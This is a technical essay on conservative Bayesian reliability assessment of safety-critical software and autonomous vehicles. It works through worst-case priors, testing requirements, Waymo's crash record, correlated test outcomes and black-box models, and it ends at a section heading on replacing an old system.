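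The lower limit L matters when failures have occurred. A system with an extremely low pfd would almost never fail, so if the assessor's favourable belief is placed on such low values, a single failure greatly weakens it. The worst-case prior therefore often puts u at L. The table shows the total number of demands, including one that fails, needed for 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001. As before, θ is 90% and the target is 0.0001.

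| Lowest possible pfd (L) | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 7,072 |
| 0.000001 | 9,312 |
| 0.000000001 | 16,207 |

Each tenfold reduction in L adds about 2,300 demands. If L were zero, no number of successes would be enough, and a belief in perfection is fragile in the same way. An assessor who expects some failures therefore has to justify a lower limit as well as a belief that the system is good. The limit helps, even though it seems to be bad news about the system, because it stops the worst-case prior from putting all the favourable belief on rates that one failure would make almost impossible.

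The formula applies only when the bound b is above the target. For any stricter bound, the guaranteed confidence is zero, however long the test, because all of the favourable belief could lie just below the target. Zhao and colleagues see this as a strength, since the assessor has given no reason to believe in anything better. An assessor who wants to claim a stricter bound has to justify a belief about a lower rate.

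### Any number of beliefs

For several years, researchers solved these problems with a new proof for each combination of beliefs and claims. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 article, mentioned earlier, gives a general solution for one important claim, the chance of surviving m further demands. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into any number of intervals and states the probability that the pfd lies in each. The solution also applies when the record contains failures.

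The first step is to prove that, for any prior that agrees with the assessor's beliefs, some set of points, one per interval, gives exactly the same chance of survival. This reduces the search through infinitely many distributions to a search for a few numbers.

If the record contains no failures, a single pfd, a, determines where all the points go. Intervals entirely below a have their points at their upper ends, and intervals entirely above it have theirs at their lower ends. The interval that contains a has its point at a. Every point is thus as close to a as its interval allows. Salako and Muhammad prove that after n successes, the worst-case chance of survival, S, satisfies

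S = (1 − a)^m (m + n)/n

This equation gives a if S is known, and the positions of the points give S if a is known. Only one pair of values, called a fixed point, satisfies both conditions. To find it, the assessor guesses S, calculates a, places the points, recalculates S, and repeats until S stops changing.

The expert in the earlier example assigns a probability of 50% to perfection, 49% to pfds up to 0.0005, and 1% to anything higher. If the system now passes 4,602 demands, the chance that it fails on the next one is 1 − S, with m equal to 1. Starting from a guess of zero, the calculation gives 0.0000582 after one round and 0.0000602 after two, and it does not change noticeably after that. The worst-case prior has its 49% at a pfd of about 0.00028.

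The 2011 formula for a possibly perfect system keeps that 49% at 0.0005 and gives a chance of failure of 0.000045, about a quarter below the true worst case. After such a long test, a pfd of 0.0005 is no longer very believable, so putting the 49% at a lower pfd, which could more easily have passed, gives a higher chance of failure. The mistake does not affect the earlier figures for 50 and 1,000 demands, but it shows how easily intuition about the worst case can mislead even the method's inventors.

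When the record contains failures, there is also a pfd that repels nearby points, and the point in the lowest interval moves to zero. A system with a pfd of zero cannot have failed, so the probability in that interval drops out of the calculation. With only two intervals, all the remaining probability can lie near a pfd of 1, so the guaranteed chance of survival is zero. Salako and Muhammad therefore recommend at least three intervals, so that the assessor can express a belief that the pfd is very small but not zero. For example, if the intervals end at 0.000001, 0.0001 and 1, further successes after one failure can raise the guaranteed chance of surviving 1,000 demands towards 90.5%, the chance for a system with a pfd of 0.0001.

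Each additional justified belief makes the worst-case result less pessimistic. As the assessor adds more and narrower intervals taken from a complete prior, the result approaches the one that an ordinary Bayesian calculation gives for that prior. Conservative inference is therefore consistent with using a full prior when the assessor can defend one.

### Whose belief is the worst-case prior?

In Bishop and colleagues' example, the worst-case prior after 50 demands allows only two values for the pfd, exactly 0.0005 and exactly 0.02. The higher value is 0.092 after 10 demands and 0.0015 after 1,000. No sensible expert thinks that the pfd must be one of two exact values, and a real prior cannot change with the number of demands, because it describes what someone believed before the test began. Salako and Muhammad explain that the assessor's actual beliefs are the constraints, which are the few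 probabilities the assessor stated.

The worst-case prior is best thought of as the choice of a critic who accepts the assessor's stated beliefs, sees the test results and the exact claim, and then picks the prior least favourable to the claim. If confidence in the claim still reaches the required level, it does so under every prior consistent with those beliefs, whatever the assessor believes about the rest of the range. If it falls short, the system may still be excellent, but the stated beliefs and the test record are not enough to support the claim. The assessor can then either test for longer or look for evidence to support another belief.

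The method takes the expert's constraints as given, so it does not protect against an expert who is overconfident about them. Suppose the expert who claimed 99% confidence in 0.0005 should have claimed only 80%. After 50 failure-free demands, the bound would be 0.0022, nearly four times the 0.000573 that the expert reported as conservative.

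## How much do the answers differ on the same test record?

Two assessors can disagree by a factor of ten about how much testing the same claim needs, depending on what each assumed beforehand. For an autonomous vehicle, for example, the claim might be that it causes deaths no more often than human drivers do. Zhao and colleagues compared several methods of assessing this claim, starting from a widely cited classical calculation.

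### Matching human drivers

That calculation comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2016. The benchmark is again the human probability of a fatality event per mile (pfm) in 2013, 1.09 × 10^−8, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Classical 95% confidence requires a distance n that a vehicle with exactly this pfm would have only a 5% chance of driving without a fatality:

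n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years, even if nobody died. If the cars' true fatality rate were 20% below the human one, they would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating that they were safer, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving the cars before selling them.

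A uniform prior also gives 275 million miles, and the Jeffreys prior about 176 million.

For conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), Zhao and colleagues set the target ε at 1.09 × 10^−10, a hundred times better than human drivers, and give the assessor prior confidence θ that the vehicle meets it. In the worst case for a clean record, the vehicle either just meets the target or is just worse than the claimed bound p. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each fatality-free mile multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), so after n miles

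posterior odds ≈ θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

Here p is the human rate, so p − ε is 1.079 × 10^−8. 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who was 90% sure of the target starts with odds of 9 to 1, so the road test has to multiply them by 19/9, or 2.11. The natural logarithm of 2.11 is 0.747, and dividing it by 1.079 × 10^−8 gives 69 million miles. An assessor who was only 10% sure starts with odds of 1 to 9, so the test has to multiply them by 171. The natural logarithm of 171 is 5.14, which gives 476 million miles.

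The table also shows how confident each method would be after the same two clean records.

| Method | Prior belief that the vehicle matches human drivers | Confidence after 69 million clean miles | Confidence after 275 million clean miles | Clean miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1 in 92 million | 53% | 95% | 275 million |
| Jeffreys prior | 1 in 15,000 | 78% | 98.6% | 176 million |
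| CBI, 90% sure of the target | at least 90% | 95% | 99.4% | 69 million |
| CBI, 10% sure of the target | at least 10% | 19% | 68% | 476 million |

The uniform prior is far more pessimistic than the prior of the assessor who is 10% sure, yet it requires 200 million fewer miles, because nearly all the probability it gives to unsafe vehicles is on ones with failure rates so high that a short drive would reveal them.

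The required distance is as low as 69 million miles mainly because the assessor is already 90% sure before the road test begins. Driving that far without a fatality is weak evidence, since a vehicle exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of doing it. The test raises the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, and someone who started out 95% sure would not need a road test.

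The saving also depends on how far the claim is from the target. With 90% prior confidence, CBI needs more miles than the classical method when the claimed rate is less than about a third above the target. For less demanding uses, such as farm vehicles on restricted land, the claim might be one failure in 1,000 miles, and a few thousand miles without a failure would be enough under any of these methods.

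### After a fatality

Zhao and colleagues repeat the comparison for two records that include deaths. In the first, there has been one fatality and the company wants to claim a pfm below 4.12 × 10^−9, a little over a third of the human rate. In the second, there have been 43 fatalities and the company wants to claim a pfm below 8.72 × 10^−9, which is 20% below the human rate. The table gives the total miles needed for 95% confidence.

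| Method | One fatality | 43 fatalities |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.95 billion | 6.33 billion |
| CBI, 90% sure of the target | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

The paper's table has a "classical" row with much lower figures. Each is roughly the number of fatalities divided by the claimed rate, which gives the distance at which that many deaths would be expected, not a 95% bound. A true classical 95% bound needs one mile more than one from the uniform prior.

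After 43 deaths, the uniform and Jeffreys priors require nearly the same number of miles, as default priors usually do when there are many failures, but CBI requires twelve times as many. After one fatality, most of the gap between CBI and the default priors comes from the floor, the lowest pfm the assessor considers possible, here 10^−15. The worst-case prior places the favourable belief at the floor, so a single death divides the odds in its favour by about 4 million. Raising the floor to 10^−12 would cut the requirement from 3.88 to 2.2 billion miles. If the favourable belief were placed at the target pfm, 1.09 billion miles would be enough, slightly less than under the uniform prior.

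A higher floor cannot close the gap after 43 deaths. A vehicle that met the target would cause fewer than one death in 6.4 billion miles, so 43 deaths contradict the assessor's only favourable belief. CBI supports the claim only at 78.9 billion miles, when the observed rate is one sixteenth of the rate claimed. Zhao and colleagues defend the extra distance on grounds of public safety, but a regulator is unlikely to need that much evidence. It would be more sensible to ask whether the assessor can justify some belief in rates between the target and the claim, all of which the method currently treats as impossible.

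Zhao and colleagues also consider a company whose cars have a clean record that supports some claim at the required confidence, until one of them is involved in a death. Investigators find no design fault, so the company blames bad luck and asks to continue testing until it can make the same claim again. Suppose it had driven 69 million miles and had just shown, with 90% prior confidence, that its cars matched human drivers. By the paper's formula, it would need about 1.5 billion more fatality-free miles. With a uniform prior, a company that had a fatality after 275 million miles would need only about 160 million more.

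A longer clean record supports a stricter claim, which at first takes more miles to restore after a fatality. The extra distance peaks at about 66 billion miles, for a company with 21 billion clean miles behind it. It then drops and levels off at 1/ε, or 9.2 billion miles, whatever the prior confidence and the confidence required. This is the average distance between fatalities for a vehicle that just meets the target. Once the record is long enough for the extra distance to level off, the claim is almost as strict as the target, and the worst-case prior puts the favourable belief at the target instead of the floor. No driverless fleet has driven anywhere near these distances, so for now the 1.5 billion miles matter more.

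### Keeping a prior's probabilities but not its shape

The methods in the vehicle example start from different beliefs, so it is unclear how much of their disagreement comes from those beliefs and how much from the shape of the prior. Salako and Muhammad separate the two. They start with the uniform prior on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) and keep only three of its probabilities: one in a million that the pfd is at most 0.000001, 99 in a million that it is between 0.000001 and 0.0001, and 99.99% that it is above 0.0001. They then find the worst prior that matches all three.

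The claim is a 99% chance of surviving 46 further demands. The table gives the total number of demands needed, including those that fail.

| Failures observed | Full uniform prior | Three probabilities only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

With no failures, an assessor who assumes a uniform shape within each interval needs only a tenth of the testing required under the worst-case prior. The shape matters most for pfds above 0.0001. The uniform prior gives a probability of only 0.09% to pfds between 0.0001 and 0.001, where a system could pass a long test and still fail later. The worst-case prior concentrates the whole 99.99% probability of a pfd above 0.0001 at about 0.00024. A system with that pfd has a one in three chance of passing the shorter test of 4,602 demands, so a pass is only weak evidence against that pfd.

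After nine failures, the partial prior still needs more than five times as many demands as the uniform prior, and Salako and Muhammad find that the ratio levels off above one as failures increase. The gap is similar for two other claims that 4,602 clean demands support under the uniform prior. With only the three probabilities, supporting a 90% chance of surviving 500 more demands takes 49,322 clean demands, and an 82% chance of surviving 1,000 takes 51,882.

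Removing the unjustified shape multiplied the required testing by ten in this example, but not every careful assessor would need that much more. The three retained probabilities are very pessimistic, since they make the assessor 99.99% sure that the pfd is above 0.0001. Nobody with that opinion would submit the software for a reactor. The expert from the previous section, who gave perfection a probability of 50% and was 99% sure that the pfd was at most 0.0005, would need only about 580 clean demands for the same claim, using the same conservative method. That is about 1/80 of the number required with the pessimistic probabilities, though the expert would have to justify those beliefs.

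### Is the prior confidence just as arbitrary?

A critic could say that CBI only moves the arbitrary choice from the prior distribution to θ. Changing θ from 90% to 10% raises the required distance from 69 million to 476 million miles, a much larger change than switching from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior. A company that wants a short road test has an incentive to report a high θ.

Zhao and colleagues answer that evidence can support a value for θ. They would start with the proportion of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved to be free of safety faults in long use. They would lower this figure to allow for doubts about the data and raise it after failure-free simulation. Much of the confidence could come from a separate safety system that only has to bring the car to a safe stop. Such a system is fairly simple and may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify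 it by conventional methods. The uniform prior's figure of one in 92 million, by contrast, is not based on engineering evidence.

Stating θ also makes disagreements easy to measure, because halving the prior odds always adds 64 million miles to the test. If a reviewer thinks the evidence justifies a θ of 80% instead of 90%, the requirement rises from 69 to 144 million miles. At 50%, it is 273 million, almost the same as the classical figure.

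This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that anyone can justify a prior belief of 90%. By the rule of succession, an assessor with no other information would need eight earlier vehicle designs that all met the target to reach 90%. Showing with 95% classical confidence that even one design had met it would take 27.5 billion fatality-free miles. The belief therefore has to come from engineering arguments rather than the road records of earlier vehicles. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that supporting such strong beliefs still "requires investigation".

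An assessor can make the prior belief easier to defend by claiming less. An assessor who is 90% sure that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs a clean record of 69 million miles. If the belief is only that the vehicle is ten times safer, held with the same confidence, the requirement rises to 76 million miles. For twice as safe, it rises to 137 million, which is still half the classical figure. The hundredfold target saves little driving compared with the tenfold one and makes the belief much harder to defend, so there is little reason to use it.

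### The driverless record in late 2026

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. It was driving over 4 million miles a week earlier in the year, so it probably passed 275 million early in July. The classical distance is now achievable, but the cars covered most of it while already carrying paying passengers, so the evidence came too late to help decide whether to let them start.

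The human benchmark has also changed. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, and a range of 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. Showing that a system matches the 2022 rate takes only 224 million fatality-free miles.

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its figures imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so between zero and about three may have been fatal. The table shows the confidence each method gives that the cars match the 2013 human rate, treating each fatal crash as one fatality event. The last column is for an assessor who is 90% sure that the cars have at most half the human rate and certain that their rate is at least 10^−9.

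| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | CBI, hundredfold target, floor 10^−15 | CBI, half the human rate, floor 10^−9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.8% | 98.5% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| 1 | 79% | 88% | 0.002% | 92% |
| 2 | 57% | 69% | almost 0 | 53% |
| 3 | 34% | 45% | almost 0 | 9% |

With no fatal crashes, all four methods give about 95% or more. With one fatal crash, they range from almost zero to 92%, and the two conservative results are at opposite ends. The difference is mainly due to the floor. A floor of 10^−15 may suit deaths caused by a burst tyre, but Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. In November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, a speeding car in Phoenix hit a stationary Waymo, and one person was taken to hospital with life-threatening injuries.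 Better driving software can do little to prevent such a crash, so the lowest possible rate for this kind of count must be well above 10^−15. The 10^−9 floor is only an illustration. An assessor would have to derive a floor from crash statistics and avoid setting it too high, because after a fatality a higher floor makes the result more favourable.

The comparison is also imperfect because the benchmark counts deaths, and one crash can kill several people. The benchmark covers all American roads, including motorways and places with snow, while Waymo operates in a few warm cities. The calculation assumes that the pfm stayed constant, although Waymo has changed its software and added cities.

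The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about three instead of 58), and 82% fewer causing any injury. With a uniform prior, the serious-injury record gives 99.7% confidence that the cars' rate is below a fifth of the human rate. With CBI, even an assessor who was only 10% sure beforehand that the cars had reached a fifth of the human rate becomes practically certain that they do better than human drivers, provided the floor is again 10^−9. The choice between these priors therefore hardly matters when judging whether the cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers.

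Insurance data show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars. But the average may hide weaknesses. An earlier study cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found that automated vehicles had fewer accidents than human drivers in most matched situations, but 5.25 times as many at dawn or dusk and about twice as many when turning.

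Fewer serious injuries are a good reason to raise θ for a claim about deaths, though they don't prove that there are fewer deaths, since fatal crashes may have different causes. Waymo's simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, is another good reason. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. An assessor could use both to defend a belief that the cars have at most half the human death rate, but neither comes close to supporting 90% confidence that they are a hundred times safer.

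## When does a cautious assumption turn out optimistic?

A worst-case prior is the worst only for a particular claim, test record and model of how that record arose. If an assessor changes any of these but keeps the prior, the result is no longer guaranteed to be conservative and can be optimistic, even though every assumption sounds cautious. Some mistakes of this kind, such as restarting a test from zero after each repair, look like good practice.

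### A separate worst case for each claim

Zhao and colleagues examined what happens when an assessor finds the worst-case prior for one claim and then uses it for another. The effect is easy to reproduce with the earlier example of an assessor who is 90% sure that the pfd is at most 0.0001.

As before, a critic who wants to lower confidence that the pfd is below 0.001 puts the other 10% just above 0.001. A critic who wants to raise the expected pfd puts that 10% roughly 1/n above the target after n failure-free demands, which is a pfd of about 0.01 after 100 demands and 0.0005 after 2,663. The table gives the result for each claim with the prior meant for it and with the prior meant for the other claim.

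| Failure-free demands | Confidence that pfd < 0.001, right prior | Same, wrong prior | Expected pfd, right prior | Same, wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.8% | 96.2% | 0.00049 | 0.00018 |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.00014 | 0.00014 |
| 2,663 | 99.0% | 100% | 0.000115 | 0.000109 |

The two priors happen to coincide at about 1,150 demands. By 2,663 demands, the prior for the expected pfd puts its 10% probability below the bound. No system in that prior then exceeds the bound, so it gives 100% confidence that the bound is met.

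Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of error for vehicles, and it was always optimistic, in both directions of misuse. It had to be, because the true worst case is the lowest confidence that any permitted prior gives.

### Raising a pfd to a power

For the next demand, an assessor can use Bishop and colleagues' upper bound on the expected pfd, E, in place of the true pfd. Over many demands, the true pfd is unknown but stays the same, and each success makes a low pfd more believable. Calculating the chance of surviving m demands as (1 − E)^m ignores this, because it treats the assessor's doubt as if someone drew a new system before every demand.

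For survival, the mistake is on the safe side, because Jensen's inequality makes the average of (1 − p)^m at least as large as (1 − E)^m. But the resulting estimate can be too low to be useful. After 4,602 demands without a failure, the expert who gave perfection a probability of 50% could claim that the next demand would fail with a probability of at most 0.00006. Applying that bound independently to each of 100,000 more demands gives a 0.24% chance of surviving them all. By the expert's own beliefs the chance is at least 50%, since a perfect system would survive them all.

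For repeated failures, the mistake underestimates the risk. For the expert who is 99% sure that the pfd is at most 0.0005 and has seen no tests, the bound is 0.0105. Suppose the plant sends a second demand whenever the system fails on the first. Squaring the bound gives a 0.00011 chance that both fail. But in the worst case, a system that fails once nearly always fails again, so the true chance is 0.01, about 90 times higher.

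Inferring a pfd from a survival probability is also optimistic. A 90% probability of perfection guarantees at least a 90% chance of surviving 10 million demands, about the same chance as a known pfd of 10^−8 would give. But after 1,000 clean tests, the same belief still allows a chance of up to 0.00004 that the next demand fails, nearly 4,000 times that pfd.

Littlewood and Wright warn about a related shortcut in classical statistics, the "plug-in" rule, which treats the best estimate of the pfd as the true value. After a test with no failures, the usual estimate is zero, so the rule predicts that the system will never fail. After one failure in 6,635 demands, it gives an 86% chance of surviving 1,000 more, compared with 76% from a uniform prior. The optimism comes from the low estimate, not from the power. An assessor can avoid all these errors by calculating the survival probability directly,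 with the worst-case prior for survival.

### Restarting the test after a repair

During discussions about testing a reactor protection system, someone proposed that after a failure, the developers would repair the fault and the software would have to pass the original test again from the beginning. This rule seems cautious because it gives the software no credit for its earlier successes, but Littlewood and Wright point out that it also ignores the failure.

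Their alternative is the earlier calculation that keeps the whole record and assumes no benefit from the repair. The table compares the number of further failure-free demands needed after one failure, starting from a uniform prior and an original test of 4,602 demands.

| Demand on which the system fails | Restart | Keep the record: 99% confidence that pfd < 0.001 | Keep the record: 99% chance of surviving 46 demands |
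|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Restarting after a failure is too lenient if the claim is about survival, no matter when the failure occurs. If the claim is about confidence in a bound, restarting is too lenient after an early failure but stricter than necessary after a late one.

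The version for continuous operation shows why. With a flat prior on the failure rate, a failure-free test of length T gives a chance T/(T + t) of surviving a further period t. With one failure during the test, the chance is (T/(T + t))^2. If the regulator requires a survival probability s, the test must last t/(1/s − 1) with no failures and t/(1/√s − 1) with one. The second length is 1 + 1/√s times the first, which is always more than double, so even if the failure comes at the last moment of the original test, the additional testing must last longer than the original test.

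Littlewood and Wright think a rule for critical systems should behave like this, because a failed test counts against the software and perhaps the people who wrote it. Under the restart rule, even a poor system will pass eventually if its owners keep trying. A system with a pfd of 0.0011 has a 0.63% chance of completing 4,602 demands without failure. If the repairs made no difference, it would pass after about 143,000 demands on average, which is not many for a simulator. If earlier results still count, the total needed for 99% confidence rises to 8,402 demands after two failures and 18,778 after nine, and a bad system may never reach the required total.

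Littlewood and Wright give developers no credit for removing a fault, because nobody knows how much that fault contributed to the pfd. The little evidence available suggests that such contributions vary by several orders of magnitude and can be very small.

One good argument for the restart rule is that if the repair introduced a worse fault, it makes little sense to credit the repaired program with the old program's successes. Until a model allows for this, a regulator who wants confidence in a bound could require the longer of the two tests. After a failure on demand 4,000, that means 4,602 further demands instead of 2,635.

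### Doubt about independent tests

Every calculation so far in this section assumes that test outcomes are independent. To find out how much depends on this, Salako and Zhao replaced the independent model with a slightly more general one. It has two unknowns, the pfd p and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. Outcomes are independent if λ equals p. They cluster if λ is larger, and tend to alternate if it is smaller. The chance of n successes in a row is

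(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n − 1)

If outcomes are independent, the probability of passing a test of n demands is (1 − p)^n. If they are perfectly clustered (λ = 1), every outcome repeats the first, so the probability is 1 − p. A system with a pfd of 0.001 then has a 99.9% chance of passing a test of any length.

This model produced the result mentioned earlier, in which a 5% doubt about clustering eventually drives confidence towards zero. The conservative figure was close to the ordinary Bayesian one at first, and remained close for longest under the prior most favourable to the claim. A 5% doubt about alternation had no visible effect, because alternating outcomes would have produced failures.

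This work still needed a complete prior for the pfd. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) removed that requirement. We can apply its result to the assessor who is 90% sure that the pfd is at most 0.0001 and wants to claim 0.001. Suppose this assessor gives clustering a probability of only 1%.

| Failure-free demands | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
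|---|---|---|
| 2,663 | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| 4,500 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 38% |

With this small doubt, confidence peaks at about 98.1% and never reaches 99%, because even a good system is unlikely to produce a very long clean record. If tests are independent, a system with a pfd of 0.0001 has only a 0.7% chance of completing 50,000 demands without failure. A system with a pfd of 0.001 and perfect clustering has a 99.9% chance, so the longer the clean record, the more strongly it supports the clustered system.

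Clustering can have ordinary causes. The test generator may never produce the inputs that trigger the fault, or the mechanism that checks the responses may miss failures. In either case a bad system would keep passing, and running more of the same tests would not reveal the fault.

The effect can be large. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system that cannot be perfect passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.000047. If the assessor instead gives clustering a probability of 0.35%, that bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

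A belief in perfection prevents the collapse, because a perfect system also passes every test. If the assessor's 90% were a probability of perfection, confidence in the bound would keep rising toward a limit of 98.9%, because further passed tests could not distinguish a perfect system from a perfectly clustered one.

A few failures can help an assessor gain confidence in a system. If a system fails once and then succeeds many times, its outcomes cannot be perfectly clustered, because then they would all be failures or all be successes. Confidence can therefore approach certainty, although this takes far more testing than a model that assumes independent outcomes would require, and more still if two failures come in a row. It also requires the assessor to have had a strong enough belief in the system before testing. When the failures are isolated and the probability of clustering is at least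 as high as the probability that the target is met, the guaranteed confidence is zero after any number of successes.

Once the clustered system behind this problem has succeeded, it will go on succeeding, so it is harmless until something starts a new run, such as a move from the test rig to the plant. A claim about surviving further demands in the same run might therefore hold up better than a claim about the pfd. Salako and Zhao mention survival as a more suitable measure when failure probabilities change over time, and leave open whether other measures are less sensitive to doubt about independence. For a bound on the pfd, it makes sense to look for evidence of independence before starting a long test. Testers can, for example, reset the system between demands and check that their equipment recognises a wrong response when they supply one.

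### False alarms and missed hazards

A record can also mislead because it lacks detail. In their 2026 article, Salako and Muhammad consider a vehicle's safety monitor, which can fail by braking when the planned manoeuvre was safe or by allowing a dangerous one. In their made-up log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor raises two false alarms and misses two hazards. A coarser log would show four failures without distinguishing the two types. An assessor with only this coarser log might think it cautious to use it with CBI, because it includes every failure.

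Let P be the probability of a false alarm and Q the probability of a missed hazard on each decision. The claim is an upper bound on P + Q. For n decisions with k failures of unknown type, the likelihood is

(P + Q)^k × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k)

If the assessor knows that i were false alarms and j were missed hazards, it is

P^i × Q^j × (1 − P − Q)^(n − i − j)

When there are no failures, both formulas reduce to (1 − P − Q)^n. In that case the coarse log loses no information, and all of Salako and Muhammad's conservative results agree.

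They then suppose that the monitor fails once after a long clean record. As in the vehicle example of the previous section, the assessor was 90% sure beforehand that the failure probability was at most 1.09 × 10^−10. The clean record supported some bound with 95% confidence, but after the failure it no longer does. The table shows how many more successes are needed to restore that confidence, calculated from their theorems for a single false alarm.

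| Clean decisions before the failure | Failure type unknown | Type known, each type at least 10^−15 | Type known, only the total has a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 1.42 billion | 1.50 billion | no number is enough |
| 10 billion | 56 billion | 162 billion | no number is enough |
| 100 billion | 8.9 billion | 1.6 trillion | no number is enough |
| 900 billion | 9.1 billion | 14 trillion | no number is enough |

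The requirement is infinite because the assessor has stated a tiny lower bound on P + Q but nothing about P or Q separately. A critic may therefore put all the favourable belief on a monitor that sometimes misses hazards but never raises a false alarm. Under Bayes' rule, a single false alarm then reduces that belief to zero, and no later success can restore it. If the failure had been a missed hazard, the critic would have chosen a monitor that never misses one. The critic cannot do this when the failure is not labelled as a false alarm or a missed hazard, because either monitor could have produced it.

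The assessor can close the gap by stating that P and Q are each at least 10^−15. The critic then has to leave a 10^−15 chance of a false alarm and assigns almost all of the permitted failure probability to missed hazards. After a very long clean record, this makes the observed false alarm about 100,000 times less likely under the favourable belief than an unlabelled failure would be. The bound is also within 1% of the target after 900 billion clean decisions, so each new success does little to distinguish a good monitor from a bad one. Together, these two effects explain the difference of three orders of magnitude in the last row. Raising the floor from 10^−15 to 10^−12 only lowers the requirement in that row from 14 trillion to 5.7 trillion.

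The first row matters as much as the last. With 69 million clean decisions, knowing the type of failure adds only about 5% to the requirement, provided the assessor can justify a separate floor for each type. This should not be hard, since Salako and Muhammad cite studies of pedestrian detectors in which leading systems still missed people and reported people who were not there. The infinite case is therefore mainly a reason to state the two floors before testing, and the huge finite gap arises only when a company tries to restore a claim very close to its target.

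Such long records are possible, since nearly 3,000 vehicles each making ten decisions a second would produce 900 billion decisions in a year of continuous driving. But decisions a tenth of a second apart are hardly independent. Salako and Muhammad treat independence as an approximation. When they allow for clustering in this model too, conservative confidence again rises and then falls towards zero.

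They also suggest that assessors who cannot recover the missing labels calculate the worst-case confidence for each possible split of the failures and report the lowest. With two unlabelled failures, the possible splits are two false alarms, two missed hazards, or one of each. For any given prior, the confidence calculated from the coarse log is a weighted average of the confidences for each split, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them and may be too favourable.

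### Systems treated as black boxes

Popov (2026), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects more broadly to assessments that describe a vehicle by a single unknown probability of an accident per mile. That probability normally changes with the driving conditions, as Popov (2025) also argues in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, so the prior should be a joint distribution over the failure probabilities in all conditions. Popov compared a model of this kind with CBI applied to the vehicle as a whole and found that the CBI results were not always more conservative.

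Salako and Muhammad accept the finding but deny that it contradicts the theory. CBI guarantees the least favourable result among priors that use the same evidence and the same statistical model. Popov's detailed model used information about operating conditions that the CBI calculation did not use. They reply that the CBI calculation would have been conservative by comparison if it had included those conditions. They regard their own result about false alarms and missed hazards as another example of the same effect.

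The reply is mathematically correct, but the practical objection still holds. A regulator who hears that a figure is conservative will probably assume, wrongly, that it is safe against anything the assessor left out. The assessor can't include everything, because a model with ten driving conditions needs justified beliefs about ten failure probabilities and how they are related, with less evidence for each. The sensible course is to include any detail already in the logs and repeat the calculation with it, as one would for an assumption of independence.

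A black-box record of a two-channel protection system leaves out relevant evidence, because a demand on which only one channel fails counts as a success. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found that a black-box model could be more optimistic than a model of the two channels, both with and without observed failures. Suppose an assessor gives one channel a 90% probability of perfection. The system then handles 1,000 demands, but on one of them that channel fails and only the other works. Applied to the clean system record, the calculation for possibly perfect systems described earlier gives at least a 99.6% chance of surviving 100 more demands. This figure is not justified, because it relies on the 90% probability of perfection, and the failure has shown that the channel is not perfect.

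A cautious assumption can still turn out optimistic in a more detailed model. One example is the pessimistic assumption, mentioned earlier, that an imperfect second channel fails whenever the first one does. Popov found that once the model includes the individual channels, a failure of the first channel can lead to the conclusion that the system is certainly perfect. This is because, if the first channel fails and the second works, the assumption implies that the second is perfect. An assessor who gets this result should give up the assumption, since an imperfect channel can easily work on a demand where the other fails.

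## How can evidence from earlier versions and similar systems be counted?

Another assumption that seems cautious can lead to optimistic conclusions when a new system replaces an old one. Suppose a nuclear plant is replacing its protection system, and the engineers are certain that the new system is at least as reliable as the old one. To save work, the assessor might use the posterior distribution for the old system's pfd as the prior for the new system's. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that the result can be too optimistic.

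### The old posterior as a new prior

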